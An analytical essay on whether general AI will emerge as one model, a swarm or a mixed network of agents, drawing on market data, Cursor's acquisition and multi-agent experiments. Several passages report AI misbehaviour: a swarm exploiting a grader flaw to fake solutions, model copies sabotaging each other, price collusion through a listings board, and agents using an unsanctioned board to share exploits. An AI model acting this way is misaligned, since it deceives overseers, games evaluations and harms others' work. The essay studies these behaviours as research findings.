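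Agents also inflate the token counts. In the week to 6 December 2026, 8.16 billion requests used 235 trillion tokens, or about 29,000 per request. Aubakirova and colleagues found an average of about 5,400 in late 2025. An agent often resends a long history with every request, so a model widely used for agents can have a larger share of tokens than of completed work.

Makers of general models also seem to be the main competitors at the most expensive end of the market. On 30 November 2026, spending on Google's models exceeded spending on Anthropic's for the first time that year (EconoTimes, *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter*, 2026).

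These figures cover a small and unusual part of the market. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter has just under 1 per cent of it. The service's main customers are app developers, many of them at start-ups. Its rankings leave out models that firms buy directly from the makers or from cloud companies, models that firms run on their own computers, and consumer products such as ChatGPT.

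Demirer and colleagues checked their results against records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose customers probably include more established firms. Azure processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, about as many as OpenRouter processed in the whole year. More than half of Azure's customers used only one model in a given month. The share using several rose from about 25 to 50 per cent in two years, but most of those customers relied on one model for over 90 per cent of their usage. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation rather than a lasting division of labour.

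The Azure data end in June 2025, and the sample leaves out firms that bought models elsewhere. Azure did not yet offer Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's models accounted for most usage, so Azure customers had less opportunity to use models from different developers.

Neither data source covers models that firms run privately. A firm that tunes a small model on confidential records will often want to keep it on its own computers, so specialised models could spread widely without appearing in either source.

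### What teams put inside their agents

Researchers can find some of these private models by asking the people who build the systems. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had such systems (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025).

| Choice among the 20 interviewed teams | Teams |
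|---|---|
| Used models without further training | 14 |
| Fine-tuned models on examples | 5 |
| Used a model trained with reinforcement learning | 1 |
| Used closed models | 17 |
| Combined several models | 10 |
| Wrote their own agent software, without a third-party framework | 17 |

Of the five teams that fine-tuned models, two did so consistently, to suit business settings where domain knowledge improved performance. The other three fine-tuned only for some large clients, when they had training data and the cost was justified. Four of the five also used untuned general models.

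Teams avoided tuning because it takes a lot of work and they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. Their choice shows that general models were improving too quickly for most teams to think tuning worthwhile, not that a tuned model would have performed worse. Improvement that fast is somewhat more likely on the monolithic and swarm paths.

In the survey, 59 per cent of deployed systems used more than one model. Only 22 respondents answered that question, so the figure represents 13 systems and is weak evidence for a mixed network. In the interviews, teams gave several reasons for combining models. One sent simple subtasks to cheaper models. Another kept an old model running because an upgrade could break prompts and software that depended on the old model's behaviour.

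Such dependence may also explain why a new model seems to draw little demand from other companies' users. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Demirer and colleagues found that it took usage almost one for one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and barely affected GPT-4o or Gemini. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* describes this as the usual pattern. Users may stay with a model because it has skills that others lack, or because they have built their software around it.

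Three of the interviewed teams paired chemistry models with general reasoning models, and two voice agents combined a language model with a model that produces speech. The voice agents are better evidence for a mixed network, because speaking is an ordinary human skill and specialised chemistry is not, but they are only two of the 20 cases.

Three of the 20 teams used a third-party framework, compared with 61 per cent of the surveyed systems. This difference has more to do with who supplies the coordinating software than with which models it runs.

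Pan and colleagues studied deployments that already had users, so the sample leaves out most failed projects. They found teams through their professional networks, mostly in the Americas, and recruited survey respondents largely through Berkeley events and social media. They say the results describe how practitioners work and are not fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The version published at a 2026 conference describes systems from 2025, but the researchers are following up with direct audits of deployed systems.

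### The argument from cost

Cost was one of the reasons Tomašev and colleagues gave for expecting a network of specialists. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) makes a similar argument about agents, saying that most of an agent's requests to its model are simple enough for a small model to handle. The paper acknowledges that the standard practice was to send every request to a single general model, and outlines a procedure for switching to small ones. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey of this research, adds that the main bottleneck in such systems is often coordination or moving data in and out, rather than the model's knowledge.

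A buyer's decision can be put as a rule. Let *q* be the probability that a model does a task correctly, *c* its cost per task, and *L* the loss from a mistake. The buyer should choose the small model when

(*q*_large − *q*_small) × *L* < *c*_large − *c*_small

In the earlier example, processing an invoice costs 0.2 cents with the small model and 5 cents with the large one. Suppose the small model is right 97 per cent of the time, the large one is right 99 per cent of the time, and a mistake costs $2 to fix. The large model then saves an average of 4 cents per invoice in corrections but costs 4.8 cents more to run, so the small model is cheaper overall.

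The large model costs 48 cents more per contract. If the difference in accuracy is the same but a mistake costs $1,000, the extra accuracy is worth $20 per contract, so the firm should use the large model.

The firm therefore gives the small model 99 per cent of its tasks, even though the large model is better at both kinds of task. Most of the work in an economy could move to small models in this way while the largest model remained the most general. The spread of cheap models would not be evidence of where general capability will first appear.

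There is good evidence that firms buy models less capable than those at the frontier. In December 2025, 90 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less on a combined benchmark index, while the best available model scored over 0.7. Demirer and colleagues found a similar preference for less capable models on Azure.

The recommended designs also leave the hardest work to general models. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* proposes using small models by default and large ones as a fallback for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgement and combining information from very long documents. A system that can do everything people routinely do needs all three abilities. Because the large model supplies them in this design, the network would become general only when the large model was nearly general itself.

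Cheap general models also weaken the case for specialised ones. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4-level capability fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, and that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones of similar measured capability. A firm can save money by switching to a cheaper general model, without training anything.

A custom specialist might still be slightly cheaper to run, but the savings may take a long time to cover the cost of tuning it. If tuning costs $20,000 and saves 10 cents per million tokens, the firm must process 200 billion tokens to break even, and a better general model may arrive before then. Tuning can make sense at very high volumes. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed had tuned an open model for infrastructure maintenance, using computers the company already owned.

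Many of the other teams tested the most capable models they could get and chose the one that performed best, because even an expensive model cost very little compared with the doctors or senior engineers whose time it saved. Speed was another reason to tune. Three of the four teams with strict limits on response time had tuned their models.

### Specialists at an equal price

Purchases of specialised models would be much better evidence for a mixed network if the specialists cost at least as much as the best general model and firms chose them because they did the work better. An insurer could compare the two by running both on 1,000 closed claims with the same tools and budget. If the specialist made 20 mistakes and the general model made 60, the insurer would have a reason other than price to buy the specialist.

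The advantage would also have to persist after new general models are released and appear in many kinds of ordinary work. A single superior claims model would be a useful product, but for a network of agents to be general, it would need specialists wherever the best general model falls short.

A register of such purchases could record each option's price and error rate, the reason for the choice, and whether the firm switched back after the next general model came out. It should include private models, which are missing from the public data.

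On the monolithic path, most spending on difficult work should go to general models, and cheap general models should take over routine work. Purchases should look nearly the same on the swarm path, because usage figures don't show whether a million requests came from one agent or many copies of it. On the mixed path, firms should increasingly pay full price for specialised models in ordinary work and split their spending among several models with different skills.

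The evidence fits the monolithic and swarm paths slightly better than the mixed path. General models seem to dominate the measured market, and most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used them without tuning. A reasonable estimate of the probability of seeing this pattern is 0.75 on either the monolithic or the swarm path and 0.6 on the mixed path, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.25. The invented forecaster's probabilities for the monolithic, swarm and mixed paths would move from 56, 38 and 6 per cent to about 57, 38 and 5.

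The ratio is small because private specialised models are mostly hidden from outsiders, and because firms could prefer general models for convenience whichever path AI takes. A ratio of about 4 in favour of the mixed path would be reasonable if audits found that specialised models, priced the same as general ones or higher, took a quarter of spending across several ordinary occupations and kept that share through two generations of general models.

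## Who supplies the orchestration layer, and what does its market share show?

Firms that buy models also need an orchestration layer, the scaffolds and orchestrators used to run them. A network of different makers' models can't exist without software that connects them, so growing sales of such software would be a possible sign that general AI is arriving as a network of agents.

### Five kinds of supplier

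Model makers supply their own agents. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write software, while Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work handle research, files and other office tasks. Customers normally run these agents on the maker's models.

Independent products, such as Devin from the start-up Cognition and Droid from Factory, run on other companies' models, often from several makers. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was the best-known independent product until SpaceX bought it in August 2026.

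Open-source frameworks such as OpenHands are free, so they can spread widely without earning much. Routers such as OpenRouter are a fourth kind of supplier. A router that sends one job to Claude and the next to Gemini serves both vendors' customers but does not combine the two models.

Many firms write their own orchestration software, as 17 of the 20 teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues did, though the researchers had looked for teams that build agents. Across all business AI products in 2025, firms bought 76 per cent and built 24 per cent, according to Menlo Ventures figures in Aigazine's *Enterprise AI market hits $37B as Meta's Llama slips*. In-house systems produce no sales, so market-share data don't include them. These systems may still depend on a single model maker. Anthropic told US regulators that its Claude Platform gives customers the same building blocks it uses for its own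 applications, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

### What each path predicts

If general AI is arriving as a mixed network, independent products that combine vendors should gain market share and keep their gross margins. A product's gross margin is

(revenue − cost of serving customers) / revenue

Suppose a supplier charges $100 a month for an independent agent and spends $60 of that on models and computers, leaving a margin of 40 per cent. If a model maker's agent did equally good work for $65, the supplier would have to match that price, and its margin would fall to about 8 per cent. It could keep charging $100 only if its combination of models did something extra that customers value.

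If general AI arrives as one model, model makers should build orchestration into their own products, or it should become so cheap that nobody earns much from it. The same should happen if general AI arrives as a same-model swarm, because a model maker can train copies of its model to work together. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic's filing describes a plan to eventually run millions of instances of Claude at once. Market share can therefore be evidence for or against a mixed network, but it can hardly help distinguish a single model from a swarm.

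### Spending on coding agents

The broadest recent figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. It surveyed nearly 400 people who control AI budgets at US companies and combined the results with its own estimate of the market. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) gives the 2026 totals and their growth, which together imply the 2025 figures.

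| Business spending on AI coding products | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex | about $1 billion | $24.0 billion |
| Independent products | about $3.5 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Independents' share | nearly 80% | 30% |

The independents' sales almost tripled while their share fell by more than half. Taken alone, the sales growth would support the mixed path and the fall in share would count against it. Share is the better guide here, because demand for coding agents rose so fast that almost any supplier could have grown.

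The classification is questionable, though. The two rows add up to the whole market, so Menlo either left out Microsoft's GitHub Copilot or counted it as independent. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by another venture capital firm, ranks Copilot first for coding among large companies. Menlo also counted Cursor as independent, although a model maker now owns it.

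Revenue figures for individual products are weaker evidence. Companies and analysts usually quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic disclosed a run rate of more than $2.5 billion for Claude Code in February 2026. The data firm TickerTrends extrapolated from that figure to $15.1 billion on 10 August (虎嗅网, *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？*, 2026).

OpenAI had published no such figure for Codex, so TickerTrends estimated OpenAI's whole business revenue and assumed that 45 per cent of it came from Codex, which gave a run rate of $8.8 billion. If the true share were 30 per cent, the run rate would be $5.9 billion. The reported growth of 20.8 per cent in four weeks is even less informative about Codex, because with a fixed share it is just the estimated growth of OpenAI's business revenue.

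The two estimates add up to $24 billion, the same as Menlo's figure, but they don't confirm it. Menlo reports a year's spending by businesses, while TickerTrends estimates the pace of sales in one month, and Claude Code grew sixfold that year.

### Users and traffic

Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June, about a fifth of them office workers rather than developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By late August OpenAI had about 20 million, but that number also covers ChatGPT Work. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) notes that when OpenAI announced its milestones in July, it did not say how often or in what way someone had to use the products to count as active. Some of the new users may be ChatGPT customers who tried an agent once.

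There is less evidence about general office agents. Anthropic says that Cowork, released in January 2026, grew faster than Claude Code had at the same age. But Rijo reports that customers on Anthropic's business plan who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. Most of the reliable evidence about orchestration therefore concerns programming, where tests can quickly show whether an agent's work is correct.

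Enterprise Technology Research surveyed about 500 firms on which models they used and planned to keep using. In March 2026, 56 per cent named OpenAI and 48 per cent named Claude, according to SaaStr's *Who's winning enterprise AI now*. Those shares add up to 104 per cent, so between 4 and 48 per cent of the firms named both. Even if the overlap is large, firms may be using the models separately, with lawyers using one and programmers the other.

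Traffic would be a better measure than users, but OpenRouter's public rankings leave out what happens inside Claude Code and Codex.

### What revenue leaves out

Revenue figures also combine what customers pay for orchestration with what they pay for the model. Someone who pays for Claude Code is mostly paying to run Claude. If a customer pays an independent orchestration company $100 and the company pays $80 of that to Anthropic, at most $20 is for orchestration, but analysts may count the full $100 as the company's revenue and the same $80 again as Anthropic's.

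If the independents in Menlo's figures kept an average of 20 per cent of their $10.1 billion in sales after paying for models and computers, they would have about $2 billion left. Nobody publishes the actual average, but the available reports suggest thin margins or heavy costs. The Information's *Inside Cognition's Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* describes surging revenue at Cognition and several similar companies. This shows that start-ups can still grow alongside the model makers, but not that they can keep much of what they earn.

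Published market sizes are worse still. Dubach, in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, compares four figures for 2025 that the trade press all calls "the AI market":

| Source | Scope | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | US business spending on generative AI | $37 billion |
| Sum of AI companies' run rates | Worldwide | $100–135 billion |
| IDC | "AI solutions" | $307 billion |
| Gartner | All AI spending worldwide | $1,478 billion |

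The largest market figure is 40 times the smallest. A group of independents with $3.7 billion in sales would have 10 per cent of the smallest market and 0.25 per cent of the largest. Dubach argues that each figure is correct within its own scope, so averaging them would make no sense.

What market estimates cover also changes from year to year. Menlo Ventures (2025) notes that its revised estimates for 2023 and 2024 leave out the cost of running models, which its earlier reports had included. A reader comparing the original reports would therefore see a market change that came partly from the new definition. A consultancy's forecast for "AI orchestration" has the same problem if it combines routers, coding agents and older workflow software, because those products would fare differently on each path.

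### Commercial reasons for a large share

A model maker's agent might win customers because it works better. The maker can train the model inside its own scaffold and feed the model's hidden reasoning back to it, which an outside product often can't do. But quality can't explain all of Claude Code's lead over Factory's Droid, because Claude Code sold far more even though Droid beat it on Terminal-Bench when both used the same Claude model.

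Price is one possible explanation. In July 2026 OpenAI repeatedly reset its customers' usage limits and suspended the five-hour limit on several plans. Within hours of one of OpenAI's announcements, Anthropic extended a promotional price and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by half, as 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. An independent company that buys the same models at list price can't easily match such offers. If a $200 subscription includes usage that would cost $500 at list price, the independent company has to charge $500 for the same usage just to cover the cost of the models.

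Low prices don't fully explain market share, however. At more than 200 companies tracked by the analytics firm Weave, the cost of Claude Code per user more than doubled in the first half of 2026 while the number of users tripled, according to 虎嗅网. Part of the higher cost may reflect heavier use, but these companies did not choose Claude Code because it was cheap.

Bundling and distribution help large suppliers whether or not their agents are good. OpenAI moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app, where a huge number of existing users could find it. In a16z's survey, 65 per cent of large companies preferred to buy from incumbents when they could. Rojas says that once a team has built its tests and review process around one assistant, switching becomes expensive, so a supplier can keep an early lead even after losing the advantage that produced it.

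Model makers can also refuse to supply a rival. Anthropic cut off Windsurf, another coding start-up, while Windsurf was in talks to be sold. A mixed network might lose customers if one of its suppliers withdrew, even if it were the most capable system available.

### Cursor

Cursor has faced nearly all of these pressures. 鲍 recounts in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路* that the company launched its editor in 2023 and relied heavily on Anthropic's models. One employee said Cursor's purchases once made up 40 to 50 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Cursor's annual revenue passed $1 billion by the end of 2025, but for a long time its gross margin was negative, meaning it spent more on serving customers than they paid.

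Before Claude Code came out, Anthropic executives privately told Cursor's managers that it was more of a research project than a major product. On 5 January 2026, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, called an urgent staff meeting and announced that the company had to develop its own models. By February, Claude Code's run rate was about $500 million higher than Cursor's.

The result was Composer, a family of coding models that Cursor built on Kimi, an open model from Moonshot. Cursor says more than 85 per cent of the work behind the version released in May was its own. Developers liked Composer because it was fast and cheap. 钛媒体's *Cursor做到600亿美元，还是没逃出模型厂的手掌心* attributes Cursor's improved margin to its own models and cost cutting.

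So far, this case fits the mixed path quite well. An independent orchestrator added a cheap specialised model to the general ones it already offered, much as the patchwork argument predicts. Training a model doesn't by itself show that an orchestrator has moved to the monolithic path.

Cursor's next steps point toward a single model instead. It wanted much more computing power, and SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, could supply it. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). Cursor told customers that the deal would let it build stronger models that were cheaper to run, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Cursor's planned Composer 3 no longer starts from Kimi and is reportedly in the same size class as Claude Opus,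 according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX to Acquire AI Startup Cursor for $60B*. Musk also said that Grok, xAI's general model, had improved significantly after training on a lot of Cursor data. If so, some of what Cursor had learned about coding moved into a single model.

Two weeks after Cursor's sale to SpaceX, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. It also withheld its future models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI explained that Musk's companies had broken contracts before. By November, the "Models" menu on Cursor's home page linked to Grok.

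On balance, this case favours the model makers, because the leading independent decided it needed a large model of its own and then joined a model maker. But its reasons were mostly the price of models, a supplier that had become a competitor, and a shortage of computers. None of these shows that Claude and GPT together did worse work than either alone. This one case seems to justify a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.2 in favour of a single model over a mixed network.

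Cursor has the records to check whether its customers relied on combining OpenAI's models with others. If they did, its success rate on hard tasks should have dropped after OpenAI withdrew its models, even for customers who stayed. If each customer had just used a favourite model, those who preferred GPT would have left and everyone else's results would have stayed the same.

### How far to update

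A reasonable estimate is that the whole market pattern, including Cursor's sale, had a probability of 0.7 on both the monolithic and swarm paths and 0.55 on the mixed path, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 against the mixed path. The invented forecaster would move from 57 per cent monolithic, 38 per cent swarm and 5 per cent mixed to about 58, 38 and 4. A larger update would count some evidence twice, because the makers of the best models were always likely to sell the most popular agents.

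A more direct measure would look inside each task. For task *j*, let *c*ⱼ be the cost of all the model use at list prices, and let *d*ⱼ be 1 if at least two vendors' models each account for a tenth of that cost, and 0 otherwise. The multi-vendor share is

M = Σ *c*ⱼ*d*ⱼ / Σ *c*ⱼ

Suppose a firm's agents do three tasks. The first uses $10 of Claude. The second uses $6 of Claude and $2 of GPT. The third uses $1.98 of Claude and 2 cents of Gemini to name a file. Only the second task counts towards M, so M is 8/20, or 40 per cent. A survey would show only that the firm uses three vendors. Token counts could replace costs where prices are secret, but they would give more weight to cheap models that process a lot of text.

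No model maker can calculate M alone, because each sees only its own traffic. A panel of firms could calculate it by sharing their agents' logs, including those from Claude Code and Codex. Auditors should exclude tasks that switched vendors because of an outage, and rerun a sample using one vendor's models at the same cost to see whether mixing vendors had helped.

The forecaster might give M a 40 per cent chance of exceeding one quarter by the end of 2028 on the mixed path, and a 10 per cent chance on each of the other paths. A value above one quarter would then favour a mixed network over a single model by a ratio of 4, and a lower value would favour a single model by 1.5. If model makers keep cutting off rivals, M could stay low even on the mixed path. With chances of 20 and 5 per cent instead, a high value would still favour a mixed network by 4, but a low value would favour a single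 model by only about 1.2.

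## Could a general intelligence made of many agents be recognised directly?

Market shares and benchmark records are indirect signs of which path AI is taking. A more direct approach is to test a network of agents for general intelligence, as a laboratory tests a new model. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to be difficult because a patchwork of agents may have no clear moment of arrival, such as a release date.

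One proposal is to look for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, in enough domains to meet a threshold for general intelligence. Observers would monitor the hardest tasks that coalitions of agents solve, the rate at which new collaborations produce new kinds of ability, and whether stable, dense clusters appear in the graph of agents' interactions. They would also follow trends in these signs, because the change could be gradual.

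### What "alone" means

Tomašev and colleagues put no numbers on "routinely" or "enough", and they don't say what resources an agent working alone should have. An evaluator could fill some of these gaps as follows. Let P(G, *t*) be the share of attempts in which group G completes task *t*, and P(*i*, *t*) the share for member *i* working alone with the group's whole budget. The task counts in the group's favour if

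P(G, *t*) ≥ 0.8 and max P(*i*, *t*) ≤ 0.2

where the maximum runs over all members. The housing association's forty agents would fail this test if one agent, keeping notes, could get through all 400 flats.

The lone agent also needs the same tools and permissions as the group. Companies routinely let one agent read the payroll and another send payments, so a test that treated differences in access as differences in ability would wrongly attribute "collective" abilities to ordinary office software.

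The criterion also requires breadth. Tomašev and colleagues think general AI needs abilities including perception, memory, creativity and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others know and want). A network that passed only in mathematics would therefore still be far from general.

### The hardest tasks that coalitions solve

To follow this frontier, an analyst needs a common scale of difficulty, such as the time each task takes a skilled person. For every success, the analyst also needs to know which agents took part, what models they ran on, how many tokens they used, how much people helped, and how a single agent working alone did on the same task. Laboratories have most of these records for their own swarms, and other firms have them for the agents they run, but neither group publishes much.

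New models will cause the most false alarms. When Claude or Gemini improves, coalitions built on it can solve harder tasks, but so can the model by itself. Coalitions will therefore probably solve harder tasks every year on all three paths. Evidence for a network would have to come from a growing gap between what coalitions can do and what their best members can do alone.

Tomašev and colleagues also recommend watching for sudden jumps in problem-solving, especially when agents are accumulating resources and coordinating more closely. A grading error can produce such a jump. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes 100 Gemini agents that had genuinely solved 37 of 71 mathematics problems when one found a flaw in the grader. The swarm used the flaw to get the remaining problems marked as solved within 27 minutes. The agents were coordinating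 more closely, but they had not become better at mathematics.

### New collaborations and new abilities

Measuring how often new collaborations produce new abilities requires dated records of which agents worked together and what each could do beforehand. Marketplaces and cloud platforms where different firms' agents interact may have records of which agents worked together, but they have little reason to collect data on what each agent could do beforehand.

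Nobody could test every possible team in advance, because 1,000 agents can form about 8 trillion teams of five. Many abilities that seem new will therefore be old ones that nobody had looked for. Others will be flukes, because some teams will succeed by luck when many are tested, but running the successful teams again on fresh tasks would expose most of these.

The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an artificial marketplace that is a promising place to look. Its agents bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money according to their contributions, and gradually specialise. The researchers have used it in an unusually broad range of fields: mathematics, finance, scientific research, hardware design and the coordination of computing systems. The marketplace would meet this criterion if new combinations of agents kept adding abilities in those fields while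 the underlying models stayed the same. If the models also learned during the process, the evaluator would have to retest each one alone afterwards.

Outsiders can sometimes test a network without its owner's records. *Superminds Test* (2026) uses a probing agent that posts tasks on MoltBook, a social platform with more than two million AI agents, and measures how the others respond. The tasks range from difficult reasoning to combining information spread across agents to counting in sequence. Even a correct answer to the hardest task would need to be compared with what single agents can do alone, because one capable agent among the two million might have solved it without help.

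### Clusters in the interaction graph

In an interaction graph, each agent is a point and each exchange between two agents is a link. The density of a cluster with *n* agents and *e* links is

*d* = 2*e* / (*n*(*n* − 1))

or the share of possible links that exist. If an orchestrator exchanges messages with 39 agents that never contact one another, the cluster has 39 of 780 possible links, a density of 5 per cent. Forty agents chatting in a group where everyone answers everyone have a density of 100 per cent, but they may get less done. Density therefore favours one style of teamwork and could easily miss a productive hierarchy.

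*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on networks of people and AI, gives another reason to expect false alarms. According to the review, agents with similar values tend to form dense, insular clusters when they can choose their own contacts, and these clusters do worse on complex problems. Agents with more varied values build links between clusters and do better. The review also notes that many of the messages agents exchange are redundant. Agents may even talk in parallel without building on one another's work, and individual ability can't explain this failure, according to *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026).

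An analyst would need to know how the agents respond to each other, as well as which agents are in contact. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied how posts spread among AI agents. An agent's response depended on the post and on how many contacts the agent had, even when the same fraction of those contacts had shared the post. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were wrong, and an analyst could not have detected the error from the shape of the network alone. Once Baumann and Starnini measured the agents' responses in context, they could predict how posts would spread in full simulations, including the tipping points.

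Model makers and platform operators each see only some of the links between agents, and no one sees them all. To solve this, Tomašev and colleagues propose making agents trade inside a controlled market, where each has a permanent identity tied to a legal owner and a tamper-proof log records its actions. Without such identities, a stable cluster might look unstable because its owner kept deleting and recreating the agents. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that advanced agents could learn to stay just below a fixed alarm threshold, so they propose keeping the triggers secret and changing them. That would make the alarms harder to evade, but also harder for outside forecasters to check.

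### Anthropic's bug search

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) compares groups of agents to agents working separately. In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own virtual computer and the same instructions, and they shared a forum where they could coordinate and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code.

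With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws while generating about 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 while generating about 6.5 million. The coordinating agents therefore generated roughly 100,000 tokens per flaw, compared with 310,000 for the independent agents. But the independent agents were confined to the core code, and about half of the flaws the coordinating agents found were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged that both groups used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Much of the coordinating agents' advantage therefore came from being free to search elsewhere.

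The swarm found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, so at most 21 could have appeared in both sets, and 12 did. Anthropic describes the two methods as largely complementary, but the independent agents added only nine flaws to the swarm's total, while the swarm added 254 to theirs.

The swarm's agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such coordination to eventually beat uncoordinated search. But this experiment doesn't show that the group could do something no single agent could, because Anthropic did not report giving one agent the full 27 million tokens and the same freedom to choose where to search.

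### When agents depend on one another

If one agent misses a bug, another can still find the next one, but agents building a single program have to fit their work together. Anthropic gave swarms of up to 80 agents 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game. Some swarms organised themselves, some had fixed roles, and some had an agent acting as chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

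With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but these often conflicted, so few were merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes. Counting merged changes would have made Mythos Preview's agents look well coordinated when they were barely working together.

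Copies can also waste effort by making the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to make something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program. This favours mixed networks, whose members should vary more, though Anthropic tested only its own models.

Two other experiments show how a graph of interactions could mislead. Agents managing a shared job queue flooded it with 2.4 million requests, but the system accepted only 117, so heavy traffic produced almost no work. In a pricing game, agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny, even after Anthropic removed every direct channel between them. A graph of direct messages would have missed that coordination.

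### Scattered facts

Anthropic's test of scattered facts comes closest to the central question. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts were divided among individual agents. The agents discussed the choice, and then each voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model.

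In groups running on Mythos 5, a majority of agents chose the right option in about 85 per cent of episodes, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, whichever model it used.

The low scores are a little closer to chance than they look. Because a two-two tie is not a majority, four agents voting at random would give the right option the three or more votes it needs only 31 per cent of the time. But agents that pooled their facts should have scored close to 100 per cent.

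Together, the four agents had every fact they needed, and each ran on a model that could use those facts correctly. In terms of the skill game that Bullard describes, these groups covered the requirement but still failed, because agents did not volunteer what only they knew, or did not press the point once the others agreed. On a larger scale, the members of a patchwork might jointly have all the skills that general intelligence requires, and the network might still not be general for the same reason.

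The test can reveal losses from working as a group but not gains, since a perfect group would only equal the single agent. In practice, there may be no single agent with all the facts. Two hospitals might be legally unable to put their patients' records into one context window, and then even a group that loses some performance could be the best system available.

### A better group or a better model?

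Mythos 5's 85 per cent could come from a better way of working as a group or from a better model. In single-agent tests, older models could already make the right choice when they had all the facts, so Mythos 5 must have improved at sharing private facts or at listening to agents that shared theirs.

These social skills seem to belong to the model, since the groups had the same task and number of members, and Anthropic changed only the model. In a related experiment, a single agent made decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85 per cent accuracy while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. The same model was therefore better at weighing other agents' claims even outside a group.

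Another experiment complicates this explanation. Anthropic told three copies of a model to convert the same program, each into a different language, without telling them about one another. At first, copies of every model sabotaged each other's work, for example by locking out accounts or disguising their programs. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its 120 episodes, but Anthropic found that its strongest models often locked out the other copies before agreeing to one. It concludes that coordination doesn't follow automatically from greater intelligence. The experiment also weakens the idea that copies have compatible aims, because conflicting instructions were enough to set them against each other.

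On balance, the score shows that a better single model makes better groups, which fits the monolithic path and the same-model swarm equally well. A higher score from the same model under different rules would be evidence that the group itself had improved. To test this, Anthropic could require the older models to list their private facts before any of them stated a preference. If their score rose from 30 to 85 per cent, the rules would have supplied the missing ability. Anthropic could also put one Mythos 5 agent among three older ones to see whether a group needs only one agent that is good at taking in what the others say.

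Field evidence is less controlled. In the AI Village, a public experiment, models from several developers pursue goals in a shared chat. METR found in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had used an unsanctioned message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says the board made these agents more capable, because they used exploits that others had shared. So a network can gain abilities without its owner planning it, but showing that no member could have gained them alone would require a comparable run with an agent working by itself.

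### The coordination threshold

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, use an economic model to show why working well together could matter more than solo skill. They separate competence, which is skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which determines how productivity changes as an organisation grows. In their illustrative example, output per worker in a firm with *m* workers is

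*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1)

where *L* is the firm's competence and *y* its average coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. When *y* is below 1, the last factor is the growing cost of coordination. Output per worker then peaks at

*m** = 1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1

When *y* is 0.75, the value used for ordinary specialists, the best firm size is 6 workers. The best size rises to 34 when *y* is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. Once *y* reaches 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker. Greater competence raises output at every firm size but doesn't change the best size.

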